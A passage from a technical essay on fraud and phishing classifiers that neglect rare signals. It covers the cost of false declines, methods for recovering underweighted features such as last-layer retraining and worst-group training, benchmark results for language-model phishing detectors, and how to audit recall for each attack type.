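A study at the Spanish bank BBVA supports the point about variables and shows why counting errors is not enough. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) wanted to reduce the number of legitimate payments that the bank flagged as fraud. They used a log of about 900 million transactions to generate more than 200 features for each payment. Many of these described the card's past use, such as the average amount and the number of different merchants. They trained a model of 100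 decision trees and tested it on 1.852 million transactions.

The first version set the threshold to catch at least 89% of frauds. The second version multiplied each score by the payment amount before applying a threshold.

| System | False alarms | Their cost | Missed frauds | Their cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
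| New model, first version | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The first version cut false alarms by 81% and missed only 11% more frauds, but the total cost rose by half because the average missed fraud was worth €122, compared with €26 under the existing system. Weighting by amount corrected this in the second version, which still raised 54% fewer false alarms than the existing system and saved about €190,000.

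Without the features describing past use, the same kind of model raised 162,302 false alarms at the first threshold, three times as many as with them.

These savings were estimated from old records rather than measured in a live trial. All the test transactions came from cards with at least one fraud, so about 2.3% of them were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.01% in the full log. The study therefore cannot show how many false alarms the model would raise on the bank's other cards, which are the great majority.

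### What a wrongly declined payment costs

BBVA's false alarms cost about €1.10 each in this calculation. That covers only the lost interchange fee, which a card issuer earns on each payment, and it assumes that after half of the blocks, the customer abandons the purchase or uses another card. The merchant may lose the whole sale. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin, which put blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. The report also found that 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a declined payment.

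Newer figures come largely from companies that sell payment systems. One of them, BPC, estimates that false declines cost a South African card issuer $160,000 a year and a European one $42,000, according to Business Day's *How false declines on cards cost SA banks R2.6m a year* (2026). ITWeb's *False declines become hidden profit killer for SA banks* reports that the estimate is based on an issuer wrongly declining 50,000 of 10 million payments a month. That is about 27 cents per wrongly declined payment in South Africa and 7 cents in Europe. PYMNTS's *Banks Find Debit's Real Cost in False Declines and Manual Fixes* (2026) gives 24 cents for American debit cards. It also puts the staff cost of handling 25,000 disputes and other exceptions a month at $2.4 million a year, or $8 each.

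Estimates of the total are much less consistent. Business Day cites a projection by the research firm Datos Insights that false declines will cost the payments industry $297 billion by 2029, while PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* gives an estimate of $50 billion in lost revenue. Estimates of the share of consumers affected also vary. Javelin's 2015 report put it at about one in six over a year, but the firm's later report, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), put it at one in 15 for 2017. PYMNTS's *56% of Consumers Have Faced a False Payment Decline* (2026) has the highest figure, though its headline is not limited to a single year.

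Merchants seem to take the problem seriously. In the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, similar shares of fraud professionals ranked reducing fraud, improving the customer experience and cutting costs as their top priority. In earlier years, cutting costs usually ranked well behind the other two.

### When a rule on signal B pays

Suppose a rule on signal B would catch six more frauds a month and raise 300 more false alarms. If each false alarm costs c and each fraud caught saves L, the rule saves money when 6L is greater than 300c, or when L is more than 50 times c.

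| What each false alarm costs | c | Loss per fraud at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| The fee on an American debit payment | $0.24 | $12 |
| BBVA's estimate of lost fees | €1.10 | €55 |
| Staff time to handle an exception | $8 | $400 |
| A 32% chance of losing a customer worth $100 | $32 | $1,600 |

The value of $100 per customer is an assumption. For ordinary card fraud, ignoring B may well be right, because the frauds that BBVA's existing system missed averaged €26, less than half of the €55 needed. The rule would look even worse if it blocked payments and drove customers away.

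The answer changes if B is a sign of business email compromise, which causes an average loss of about $123,000 per complaint, based on FBI figures. Six such frauds would cost $738,000, while handling 300 false alarms at $8 each would cost $2,400. The rule would save money even if only one attack in 300 would otherwise have succeeded. If staff had to phone the supplier each time, at $200 a call, the rule would still break even at a loss of only $10,000 per fraud.

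These sums hold only if the company can pay for more reviews. If its review queue is already full, the rule's 306 alerts displace 306 others. If 10% of the displaced alerts are fraud, reviewers miss about 31 frauds to catch six, which is worthwhile only if frauds with signal B cost more than five times as much as the others. Ranking alerts by score multiplied by likely loss, as Wedge and colleagues did, accounts for this trade-off, but only if the score gives B some weight.

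### Whether other defences cover the gap

A company could also leave the classifier unchanged and use other controls for rare, costly attacks. A rule can send every change of bank details to a reviewer. Sender authentication can check whether an email came from a server authorized to use the sender's domain, and employees can report suspicious messages. The company could also train a separate model only on supplier fraud, so that common phishing would not dominate the average loss.

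There is some evidence that combined defences work. The Kansas City Fed (2025) notes that countries including Australia and France reduced fraud on payments made without the physical card after adopting several measures, such as stronger customer authentication and machine-learning models. The national figures don't separate the effects of these measures. South African banks also use many defences, from app approvals to malware detection, but Business Day reports that the country's gross card-fraud losses rose from about R1.5 billion in 2024 to R1.7 billion in 2025.

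Layered defences help most when they miss different attacks. Suppose three defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if all three miss every attack in a category that makes up 1% of attacks, and their other failures are independent, about 1.07% get through. That is roughly ten times as many, and more than 90% of them come from the shared category.

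Email defenses are quite likely to share blind spots. If a criminal takes over a supplier's real account, the message passes sender authentication and comes from an old, reputable domain. The recipient knows the sender and may have no reason to report the message. A second classifier trained on the same labels will not help much, because those labels count earlier attacks of this kind as legitimate. Calling the supplier on a number already on file is a better extra layer because it doesn't rely on the email.

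### When losses or attackers shift

The case for relying on strong features fails if losses are concentrated in the attacks that lack them. BBVA's first threshold is a real example of this danger, although the costly frauds there were large payments and not necessarily a rare type. In the FBI's figures, losses are similarly concentrated in certain types of crime.

Attackers can also switch to methods the filter misses. Hand argues that broad patterns in data are more likely to last than fine details. This is plausible for borrowers, most of whom are not trying to defeat a particular model. But fraudsters have a reason to change the features that get them caught, so the strongest features may be the first to weaken.

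American card data are consistent with such a shift but do not prove it. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that the fraud rate for debit payments made without the physical card kept rising through 2023. Chip cards, which are harder to copy, began to spread in 2015, so criminals may have moved online. But in the Kansas City Fed (2026) data, counterfeit-card fraud fell between 2015 and 2021 on only one of the two main types of debit network, so chip cards cannot be the whole explanation.

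A shift of this kind would quickly change the calculation for signal B. If attacks with B rose from six a month to 60 while false alarms stayed at 300, the break-even loss per attack would fall from 50 times the cost of a false alarm to five times. At BBVA's estimate of €1.10 per false alarm, that is €5.50, so the rule would save money even if each attack were a €26 card fraud. But the bank would have to notice the increase before it had a reason to adopt the rule.

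## Whether retraining or language models recover a neglected signal

Suppose the bank notices the increase and decides that its filter should use signal B. If the filter never learned to detect B, engineers have to retrain it with more examples or a new feature. If it already detects B but gives it too little weight in the final score, a small adjustment could be enough.

Engineers can easily check whether a logistic regression uses the neglected signal B, because B is an input with its own weight, which they can read off and refit within minutes. Boosted trees use B only if at least one tree splits on it. Neural networks are harder to inspect because they build their own intermediate features, and most research on recovering neglected signals concerns them.

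### Present but underweighted

The earlier layers of a neural network turn an item into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, as logistic regression does. A network could therefore compute a number that responds to B but barely use it, if the last layer gives that number a weight near zero.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence that this happens. They used Waterbirds, a dataset where 95% of the training photographs show a bird against its usual background. An ordinary network correctly classified 73.8% of the group it did worst on. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the first network had learned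 nearly as much about birds, even though it appeared to depend on the scenery.

The result was more striking when every training photograph had the matching background, with worst-group accuracy at 38.4% on ordinary test photographs and 94% on grey ones. However, these networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw any of the training data.

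A second experiment removed that head start. Kirichenko and colleagues paired an easy image (a handwritten 0 or 1) with a harder one below it, and trained a network to predict the class of the lower image. If the two halves always agreed in training, the network used only the easy half and got every test image in its worst group wrong. They then fitted a logistic regression to the network's activations. The regression could identify the lower image accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. If the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, the regression could identify cars and trucks too.

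So a neglected feature is often still present in the network, though Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which networks failed to represent some predictive features. Fraud is a harder problem because the neglected signal is rare. Every Waterbirds photograph contains a bird, which gives the network thousands of examples to learn from, while signal B appears in only 1% of attacks. A network may compute much less about signal B, and neither experiment tests whether it does.

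### Refitting the last layer

If the signal is present, engineers can leave most of the network alone. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting, and it has four steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way on all the data.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last layer's weights.
3. Collect a small set with equal numbers from each group. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background.
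4. Run this set through the frozen layers and fit a logistic regression to the numbers that come out, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Fitting the new layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million images. The table shows the results on four standard datasets. The only one not introduced so far is MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are the misleading clue.

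| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The gains are large, but the loss of average accuracy is also large for a fraud filter. In the invented email company, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy would mean 10,000 more errors per million emails, and the filter currently raises only 600 false alarms.

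Balancing the groups can also do harm when the strong feature is real rather than an artifact. Suppose the company takes 100 emails from each of four groups: phishing with signal A, phishing without it, legitimate mail with A and legitimate mail without it. A would then appear in half of the phishing emails and half of the legitimate ones, so the new last layer would learn to ignore it. That would be the aim if A were an artifact, but A is a real sign of phishing, and without it the filter would miss most of the 900 phishing emails that contain it. B would gain weight, since the set would include all 10 phishing emails with only B and probably no legitimate email with B.

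The company could instead keep its ordinary mix of mail and count each of those 10 emails ten times. If the last layer then fitted the data without restriction, an email with only B would score about 71%, although only 20% of such emails are phishing. Retraining would have recovered the signal but given it too much weight, and reviewers would see these emails before the ones with A, which are phishing 60% of the time.

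The balanced set seems to matter more than the retraining itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why last-layer retraining sometimes helps even when the retraining set looks no better balanced than the training data. In their experiments, retraining gave large improvements when the new set had a better balance of groups than the original data, and none when the balance was the same. The results did not support their initial hypothesis that training squeezes together the features of each class and fresh data undoes this.

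This weakens the claim that repair requires few resources. The repair takes almost no computing, but someone has to find examples of the neglected group first. For signal B, the company needs reviewers or victims to have identified attacks that the filter missed.

### When one feature responds to two things

In a short reply titled *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the method on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin data, nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, but no malignant lesions do. To fill the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images in the retraining and test sets.

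| Kind of image | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

The network now caught many more cancers, but its false alarms on benign lesions without a patch rose from about 6% to 22%. One likely reason is that malignant lesions make up about 12% of the original training data but half of the balanced set, so the new last layer predicts cancer much more often. The same would happen to a fraud filter retrained on balanced data if only 0.1% of real cases were fraud, and its engineers would at least have to adjust the constant term or the threshold afterwards.

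Le and colleagues also mapped the image regions that activate each neuron in the retrained network. Some neurons responded mainly to patches, and retraining had switched them off. Others responded to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these. The last layer can only raise or lower the weight of a whole neuron, so it cannot keep the response to the lesion and remove the response to the patch. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that the results may not hold for other datasets.

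In their table, the network did about equally well before retraining on malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch, which is odd if it took patches as a sign of safety. After retraining, it did 13 points better on those with a pasted patch. It may have learned to recognise the pasting, since the retraining set contained malignant images altered in the same way. If so, retraining created a new artifact, and a company that adds synthetic examples of signal B to a retraining set runs the same risk.

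### Training for the worst group

Engineers can also change the objective and train the whole network again. Worst-group training (group distributionally robust optimisation) works out the mean loss in each group and minimises the largest:

loss to minimise = max over groups g of [(1/n_g) × sum of the losses in group g]

Here n_g is the number of items in group g. A group of 10 emails then has as much influence as a group of 900 whenever the smaller group's mean loss is higher.

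Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, consider two classes that each contain a common subclass and a rare one, which makes up a share α of its class. They prove that as α shrinks towards zero, average-loss training can reach an accuracy of only order α on the worst subclass, meaning at most some constant times α. Worst-group training achieves 1 minus a term of order α, which approaches 100%.

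The proof applies to linear models with a penalty on large weights, and to a family of data distributions constructed for it. In these distributions, the line that best separates the common subclasses puts the rare ones on the wrong side. The result therefore shows how badly average-loss training can fail, but not how badly it usually does. It also doesn't give the constant, so it can't be used to predict recall on a signal found in 1% of attacks.

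On the four datasets in the first table, Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% for worst-group training. Refitting the last layer did about as well on all but MultiNLI, where it was three points lower. This is fairly good evidence that networks given ordinary training had already learned most of the useful features in these datasets, because retraining the entire network should otherwise have had a clear advantage.

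Worst-group training assumes that a classifier can do well on every group. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that are classified poorly because they are rare from groups that are inherently hard because their members resemble the other class. The invented company's 90 phishing emails with neither A nor B are a group of the second kind, since its filter cannot tell them from ordinary mail. If the company trains for the worst of its groups, the best compromise is to give every ordinary email a score of about 0.5. Scoring emails with B any higher than that would then not improve the objective.

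Leaving out the hopeless group solves this but makes the scores misleading. If the three groups are phishing with A, phishing with only B, and legitimate mail, and there is no penalty on weights, emails with either signal would score above 0.99. This is because the 600 legitimate emails with A and the 40 with B hardly affect the mean loss over 999,000 legitimate emails. The filter would catch all the attacks with B, but reviewers could no longer tell from its scores which signal was more reliable.

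### Guessing the groups

Worst-group training requires a group label for every training item, which is impossible for a kind of attack that nobody has recognised. Sohoni and colleagues try to guess the groups. They train an ordinary network and cluster the outputs of its second-to-last layer within each class. They split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary, because standard clustering methods tended to miss small ones, and filter out the spurious clusters. They then train a new network to do well on the cluster where it performs worst.

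The argument for why this should work is that a network that represents two subclasses identically must perform equally well on both. If it does much worse on one, it must place that subclass nearer to the wrong side of its decision boundary, so the two should be at least partly separable.

The clusters were rough. On CelebA, the best cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% when the researchers supplied the true groups. It barely changed on the skin data. A separate, general-purpose image network trained on far more photographs produced much better clusters on CelebA. Blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But on the other datasets, this network did worse than the original method.

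One of their tests comes closer to the rarity of signal B. They sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 after removing 95% of the eights, so that eights made up only 1.2% of their class. Ordinary training still reached 93.9% accuracy on its worst digit. Clustering raised this to 95.7%, and using the true digit labels gave 96.8%. Rarity alone did little harm here, perhaps because no single strong feature identifies the other digits in the class. This fits the idea that classifiers are most likely to neglect a rare signal when a strong feature identifies most of its class.

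Clustering would probably work poorly in the invented company. If the filter gives B no weight anywhere, it can't distinguish the 10 phishing emails with only B from the 90 with neither signal. All 100 would fall into one cluster, and training for the worst cluster would again include the 90 emails that have no signal to learn from.

### Learning from the first model's mistakes

A simpler way to find neglected items is to see which ones a biased model gets wrong. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train two networks side by side. They make the first rely on easy patterns as much as possible and direct the second towards items that are difficult for the first.

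The first network's loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies an item's usual influence on training by p^q. If q is 0.5, an item with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence and one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The weight of each item in the second network's training is

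weight = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' ordinary log-losses on the item. Suppose the second network is still undecided and gives every item a probability of 0.5. An item that the first network gets right with 98% confidence has a weight of about 0.03, and one to which it gives a probability of only 0.1% has a weight of about 0.91.

When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images of coloured digits, the method raised accuracy on test images with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. Worst-group training reached only 59.7%, even though it had labels for the colours. The method depends on networks learning the easy pattern early and the exceptions late.

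Nam and colleagues point out that networks also learn incorrectly labelled items late. They offer this as support for their explanation, but it implies a serious problem for fraud data. A rare attack and a wrong label both contradict the pattern the first network has learned, so the formula gives them equal weight.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent and that a first model gives low scores to 100 of the frauds. If customers also mistakenly dispute one in 2,000 legitimate payments, about 500 legitimate payments will be labelled as fraud, and most of them will have low scores too. About five-sixths of the low-scoring payments labelled as fraud would then be legitimate. If 10 of the missed frauds have signal B, they make up only about one in 60 of the items that the second model learns from most intensively. The dispute rate is an assumption, but when attacks are rare, even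 a tiny rate of mislabelling can produce more wrong labels than there are attacks that the filter misses.

Phishing emails mislabeled as legitimate also do damage. If a phishing email with signal A gets through and nobody complains, it enters the training data as legitimate. The first model's high phishing score disagrees with that label, so the method gives the email extra weight and trains the second model harder to classify it as safe. A missed email with only signal B does less harm, because the first model's low score matches the wrong label and the email gets little extra weight.

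Hill and colleagues describe a related method, automatic feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer. It multiplies each item's loss by e^(−γp), where γ sets how strongly to favour items with a low p. They say it works mainly because it indirectly balances the groups. The method has the same weakness, because a wrong label also produces a low p.

Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods in this field use group labels to choose their settings, even when they don't use the labels in training. An engineer who doesn't know about signal B has no such labels.

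A limited search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no tests of these repairs on fraud or phishing data. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues still used the same four datasets of photographs and general text. Tsai and colleagues' adversarial training on web addresses is probably the nearest equivalent, and it requires someone to name the bias in advance. The repairs' effect on real fraud is therefore unknown, and wrong labels are a good reason to expect smaller gains.

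### Starting from a language model

A general-purpose image network greatly improved the clusters on CelebA, which suggests that a language model could help with phishing. A language model learns from a huge range of text, including warnings about fake invoices and changed bank details, before anyone gives it a phishing label. It therefore need not depend on 10 labelled emails to recognise signal B.

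This is a good argument for models that classify items from written instructions alone. It is weaker once a company trains the model further on its own labelled mail, because that training again minimizes average loss. For example, BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, still reached only 55.6% on the worst group in CivilComments after ordinary training on labelled comments.

The largest recent comparison is *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, November 2025). Ji and Kim collected phishing pages reported between January and September 2024, removed near-duplicates and error pages, and kept 19,131 pages that imitated 253 brands. They also used 243 real websites of those brands. Six language models received each page's address, screenshot and simplified HTML, with no training examples, and could answer "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain".

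| Detector | Phishing flagged | Phishing passed as benign | Phishing marked uncertain | Real sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 7 of 243 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 15 of 243 |
| Llama | 70.1% | 28.7% | 0.2% | 16 of 243 |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 5.2% | 29.6% | 3 of 243 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 47.2% | 52.5% | 0.3% | 96 of 243 |
| Janus | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.1% | 2 of 243 |
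| Phishpedia | 35.2% | 64.6% | 0.2% | 6 of 243 |
| PhishIntention | 27.9% | 71.9% | 0.2% | 1 of 243 |

The last two rows show older detectors that recognise brands by their logos. Llama also refused to answer for 1% of the phishing pages, mostly imitations of social media sites.

GPT-4.1 called very few phishing pages benign, but it was unsure about five times as many. A company would have to either send those uncertain pages to reviewers, which uses up the alert budget, or let them through, which lowers recall.

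The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. GPT-4.1 made seven on 243 sites, a rate of 2.9% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. If that rate held for web traffic in which 0.1% of pages are phishing, only about 3% of the pages it flagged would be phishing. This is consistent with PhreshPhish, where a newer Gemini model without training examples had a lower average precision than a simple linear model.

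### Why the language models missed pages

Ji and Kim randomly sampled up to 100 misses from each model and used Gemini to sort the models' explanations into categories, which could overlap. For phishing pages that the models judged benign, the main category for every model except Qwen was "no phishing signals". It covered all 100 misses by GPT-4.1 and by Gemini, 98 by Janus, 95 by Llama and 79 by DeepSeek-VL2. Qwen had none in this category and 96 in "trusted", which covers signs that a site is safe. The "trusted" category was also common for most of the other models, covering 63 of GPT-4.1's misses and 96 of Janus's.

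These categories describe what the models wrote, which may differ from what determined their answers, and one of the tested models did the sorting. The categories also don't show whether the models overlooked a sign of phishing on the pages. About 8% of the phishing pages had neither a logo nor a login form, so some may have contained few signs to find. Still, the models cited reassuring signs often, which suggests a version of the original problem, in which familiar signs of safety may outweigh a warning sign that a model can interpret correctly.

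Another of Ji and Kim's tests shows more directly that a model can have information and fail to use it. They asked the models which brand each page imitated. Given only the screenshot, Llama was right 89.3% of the time at its most predictable setting. When they added the page's address, its accuracy fell to 63.5%, even though it still had the screenshot. The more accurate model, GPT-4.1, barely changed, going from 94.0% to 93.8%.

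The comparison provides little evidence about rare kinds of phishing. Ji and Kim collected pages imitating 1,628 brands but concentrated on the 200 most common. Those 200 brands accounted for 98% of the pages, so the choice hardly affects overall recall. But it leaves out most of the brands that attackers seldom imitate, where a blind spot would be most likely.

Speed also limits how companies can use these models. GPT-4.1 took more than five seconds per page on average, while Stripe's filter takes under 100 milliseconds per decision. A company could send only doubtful items to a language model, but as with Shuster and colleagues' agents, emails with only signal B would not be among those sent.

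### Detectors with a list of brands

The two older detectors' failures are easier to trace. Phishpedia looks for a known brand's logo on a page and checks whether the page's domain belongs to that brand. PhishIntention also looks for a login form. Both depend on a reference list of brands, and the original lists covered only 53 of the brands in Ji and Kim's phishing data.

Missing brands were probably not the main problem, because a longer brand list still left most phishing undetected. Ji and Kim added 190 brands, which covered all but 10 of the brands in the data. Phishpedia's detection rate rose from 35.2% to 43.2%, and PhishIntention's from 27.9% to 31.8%. False alarms did not increase.

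The gains were modest partly because of how the detectors work. Only 46.5% of the phishing pages had both a logo and a login form, so PhishIntention could not have caught many more than that with any list. Logos appeared on 88.9% of pages, so Phishpedia's limit was much higher. But 96% of its remaining misses fell below its confidence threshold of 0.87. Some of those pages may have had a recognisable logo that matched too weakly, in which case the misses were due to the threshold rather than the list. With only three false alarms on 243 real sites, a lower threshold might be worth testing, though the sample is too small to show how many more false alarms it would cause.

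### Machine-written phishing

Attackers can also use language models to write fluent phishing emails. A filter that relied on spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing, which used to be common signs of phishing, might miss these emails.

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 88 phishing emails, 43 written by GPT-4o and 45 by Llama 3. They had trained the classifiers on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and legitimate emails from Enron. Detection ranged from 46.6% to 100%, depending on the classifier and how the text was prepared, and most versions caught more than three-quarters of the emails.

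So fluent writing does not defeat older classifiers by itself. But the test contained no legitimate emails, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. One trained on Enron's mail might come close to flagging everything, because almost any modern email differs from office correspondence of around 2000. The researchers also asked for emails that imitated trusted brands and contained misleading links, and kept only the convincing ones. These attacks therefore had the usual strong features, and the test does not show whether the classifiers would catch attacks that lack them.

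Rewriting emails with a language model did not reduce recall in *CyberCane*, but Pajola and colleagues' detectors did much worse on their machine-written dataset. A reasonable explanation is that performance depends on how much the new emails differ from the training data, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them.

Language models may have already seen the test data. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, noticed that models sometimes recognised emails as coming from the Enron dataset. All the legitimate mail in their test came from Enron, so recognising the source could have revealed the answer, and they removed the emails that revealed it. On the 100 emails in their final test, GPT-4o-mini was 97% accurate without examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku 96% and Phi-4 90%. The small Qwen 7B was only 44% accurate, and it scored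 zero on some other tasks because it failed to answer in the required format. Adding examples to the instructions did not reliably help any of them.

### A test with a 2026 model

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) compared a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Qwen 2.5 72B in a March 2026 version of *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*. The models had to label 3,300 original emails and six machine-written variants of each as phishing, spam or valid.

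The design is useful because it separates occasional errors from consistent ones. If a model misses an email in all seven versions, the wording is probably not the reason. Given only the subject and body, Qwen called 43 phishing emails valid in every version. Gemini did this with none, though it consistently labelled some phishing as spam. When senders, links and attachment names were added, Qwen's consistent misses fell by more than half, while Gemini had one. That email was a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that a public dataset had wrongly labelled as phishing.

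This is the best evidence so far that a strong language model can avoid consistent blind spots on familiar kinds of phishing. It also shows how errors in public datasets can make a correct answer look like a miss. However, Gemini flagged 398 valid emails as phishing, compared with Qwen's 29. The extra information reduced Gemini's false alarms to 215.

The benefit of that extra information may be partly artificial. For most of the emails, a language model had invented the missing links and attachment names. Toth and colleagues allowed only deceptive or made-up domains in the phishing variants, while the spam and valid variants could use real company domains. A model could therefore do better just by checking whether a domain was official.

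The same rule excludes the attack that signal B represents, in which a criminal may write from a supplier's real account. Gemini 3.1 Pro may well associate a change of bank details with fraud, but it would have to flag a message whose sender, domain and writing style all looked right. It would also need the earlier invoices to detect the change, but the models in this test received each email on its own.

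## Measuring how well a filter catches a known rare type

None of the tests of language models covered the attack that signal B represents, so a company that worries about changed bank details has to test its own filter. Because the attack is already known, an auditor can collect examples of it, edit them, leave them out of training and look for more in the mail that the filter let through.

### Recall for each type

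The simplest check is to sort the harmful items in a test set by type and calculate recall for each type at the threshold the company uses. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) provide a good example from medical imaging in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied x-ray classifiers whose labels grouped different forms of a disease together. A radiologist labelled the separate forms only in the test images, which takes far less work than relabelling the training data.

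One of the classifiers looked for hip fractures and caught 98.1% of them.

| Type of fracture | Number in test set | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subcapital | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 95.7% |
| Subtle, in any location | 38 | 90.0% |

Cervical fractures make up 13% of the total, but these figures imply that they account for about seven of the 12 misses.

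For chest x-rays, the radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the difference with AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random x-ray showing the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who are the ones in danger. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the cases had drains. A fraud filter could make the same mistake if its training data included a flag that the bank adds to an account after confirming a fraud.

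Rarity alone doesn't make a type hard to detect. On x-rays of arms and legs, the classifier did best on images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%, probably in part because the original labels had missed 40% of those cases. An auditor should therefore measure the common types too.

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) set its threshold to stay within a false-alarm budget and tested on the most recent 20% of its transactions. The main model caught 28.1% of all fraud but 52.3% of the 300 frauds that belonged to rings, so it did not miss ring fraud disproportionately, even though ring fraud was rare. A model built for rings raised the catch rate for ring fraud to 56.7%, but the overall rate to only 28.6%.

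High recall on a type can also mean the filter flags nearly everything. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested how well language models detect money laundering, on a test set with one illicit transaction for every two legitimate ones. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, caught 99.5% of the illicit transactions without being shown examples, but its F1 score was 49.9%. After the researchers reweighted the results to match the full data, its precision was no better than if it had flagged every transaction. A report of recall by type should therefore include the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

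### What a small sample can show

If a filter catches eight of 10 attacks, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 94%. A standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the two ends:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of attacks and z is 1.96. To measure a recall of 80% to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 246 attacks of that type.

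Smaller samples can still reveal a serious failure. The invented company's filter caught none of the 10 phishing emails that had only signal B, which gives an interval of 0% to 28% for its recall on such emails. The interval is wide, but all of it is far below the overall recall of 90%.

*TraceScope* (2026) used real phishing pages to compare three existing detectors with a new system that clicks through a page as a visitor would. An analyst then sorted some of the pages by type, and 16 of those had no logo or only weak branding.

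| Detector | Caught, out of 16 | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 0 | 0% | 0–19% |
| Phishpedia | 0 | 0% | 0–19% |
| PhishVLM | 2 | 12.5% | 3.5–36% |
| The new system | 9 | 56.3% | 33–77% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts. Sixteen pages are enough to conclude that detectors built around logos do badly on pages without them, but too few to tell whether the new system catches a third of such pages or three-quarters. The new system also caught only two of 12 pages hidden behind obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, so it may have a weakness of its own.

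These intervals assume that the attacks are independent, which often isn't true. Ten emails from one gang may be little more informative than one. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), which studied phishing sent from hijacked employee accounts, therefore counted incidents instead of emails. Otherwise, an attacker who sends a hundred identical emails would count a hundred times as much as one who sends a single email to a hundred people. Payment data have the same problem. In the nine weeks of transactions used by *SR-Fraud* (2026), 235 of the 813 frauds fell in a single week. If one gang committed most of those 235, a filter's score would depend heavily on whether it recognised that gang's transactions.

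### Changing one signal at a time

Recall by type shows that a filter misses an attack but not why. A paired test can help because it compares two items that differ in one respect. The auditor takes a phishing email that contains signals A and B, removes only A, and records how the score changes. The auditor can also add B to a harmless email.

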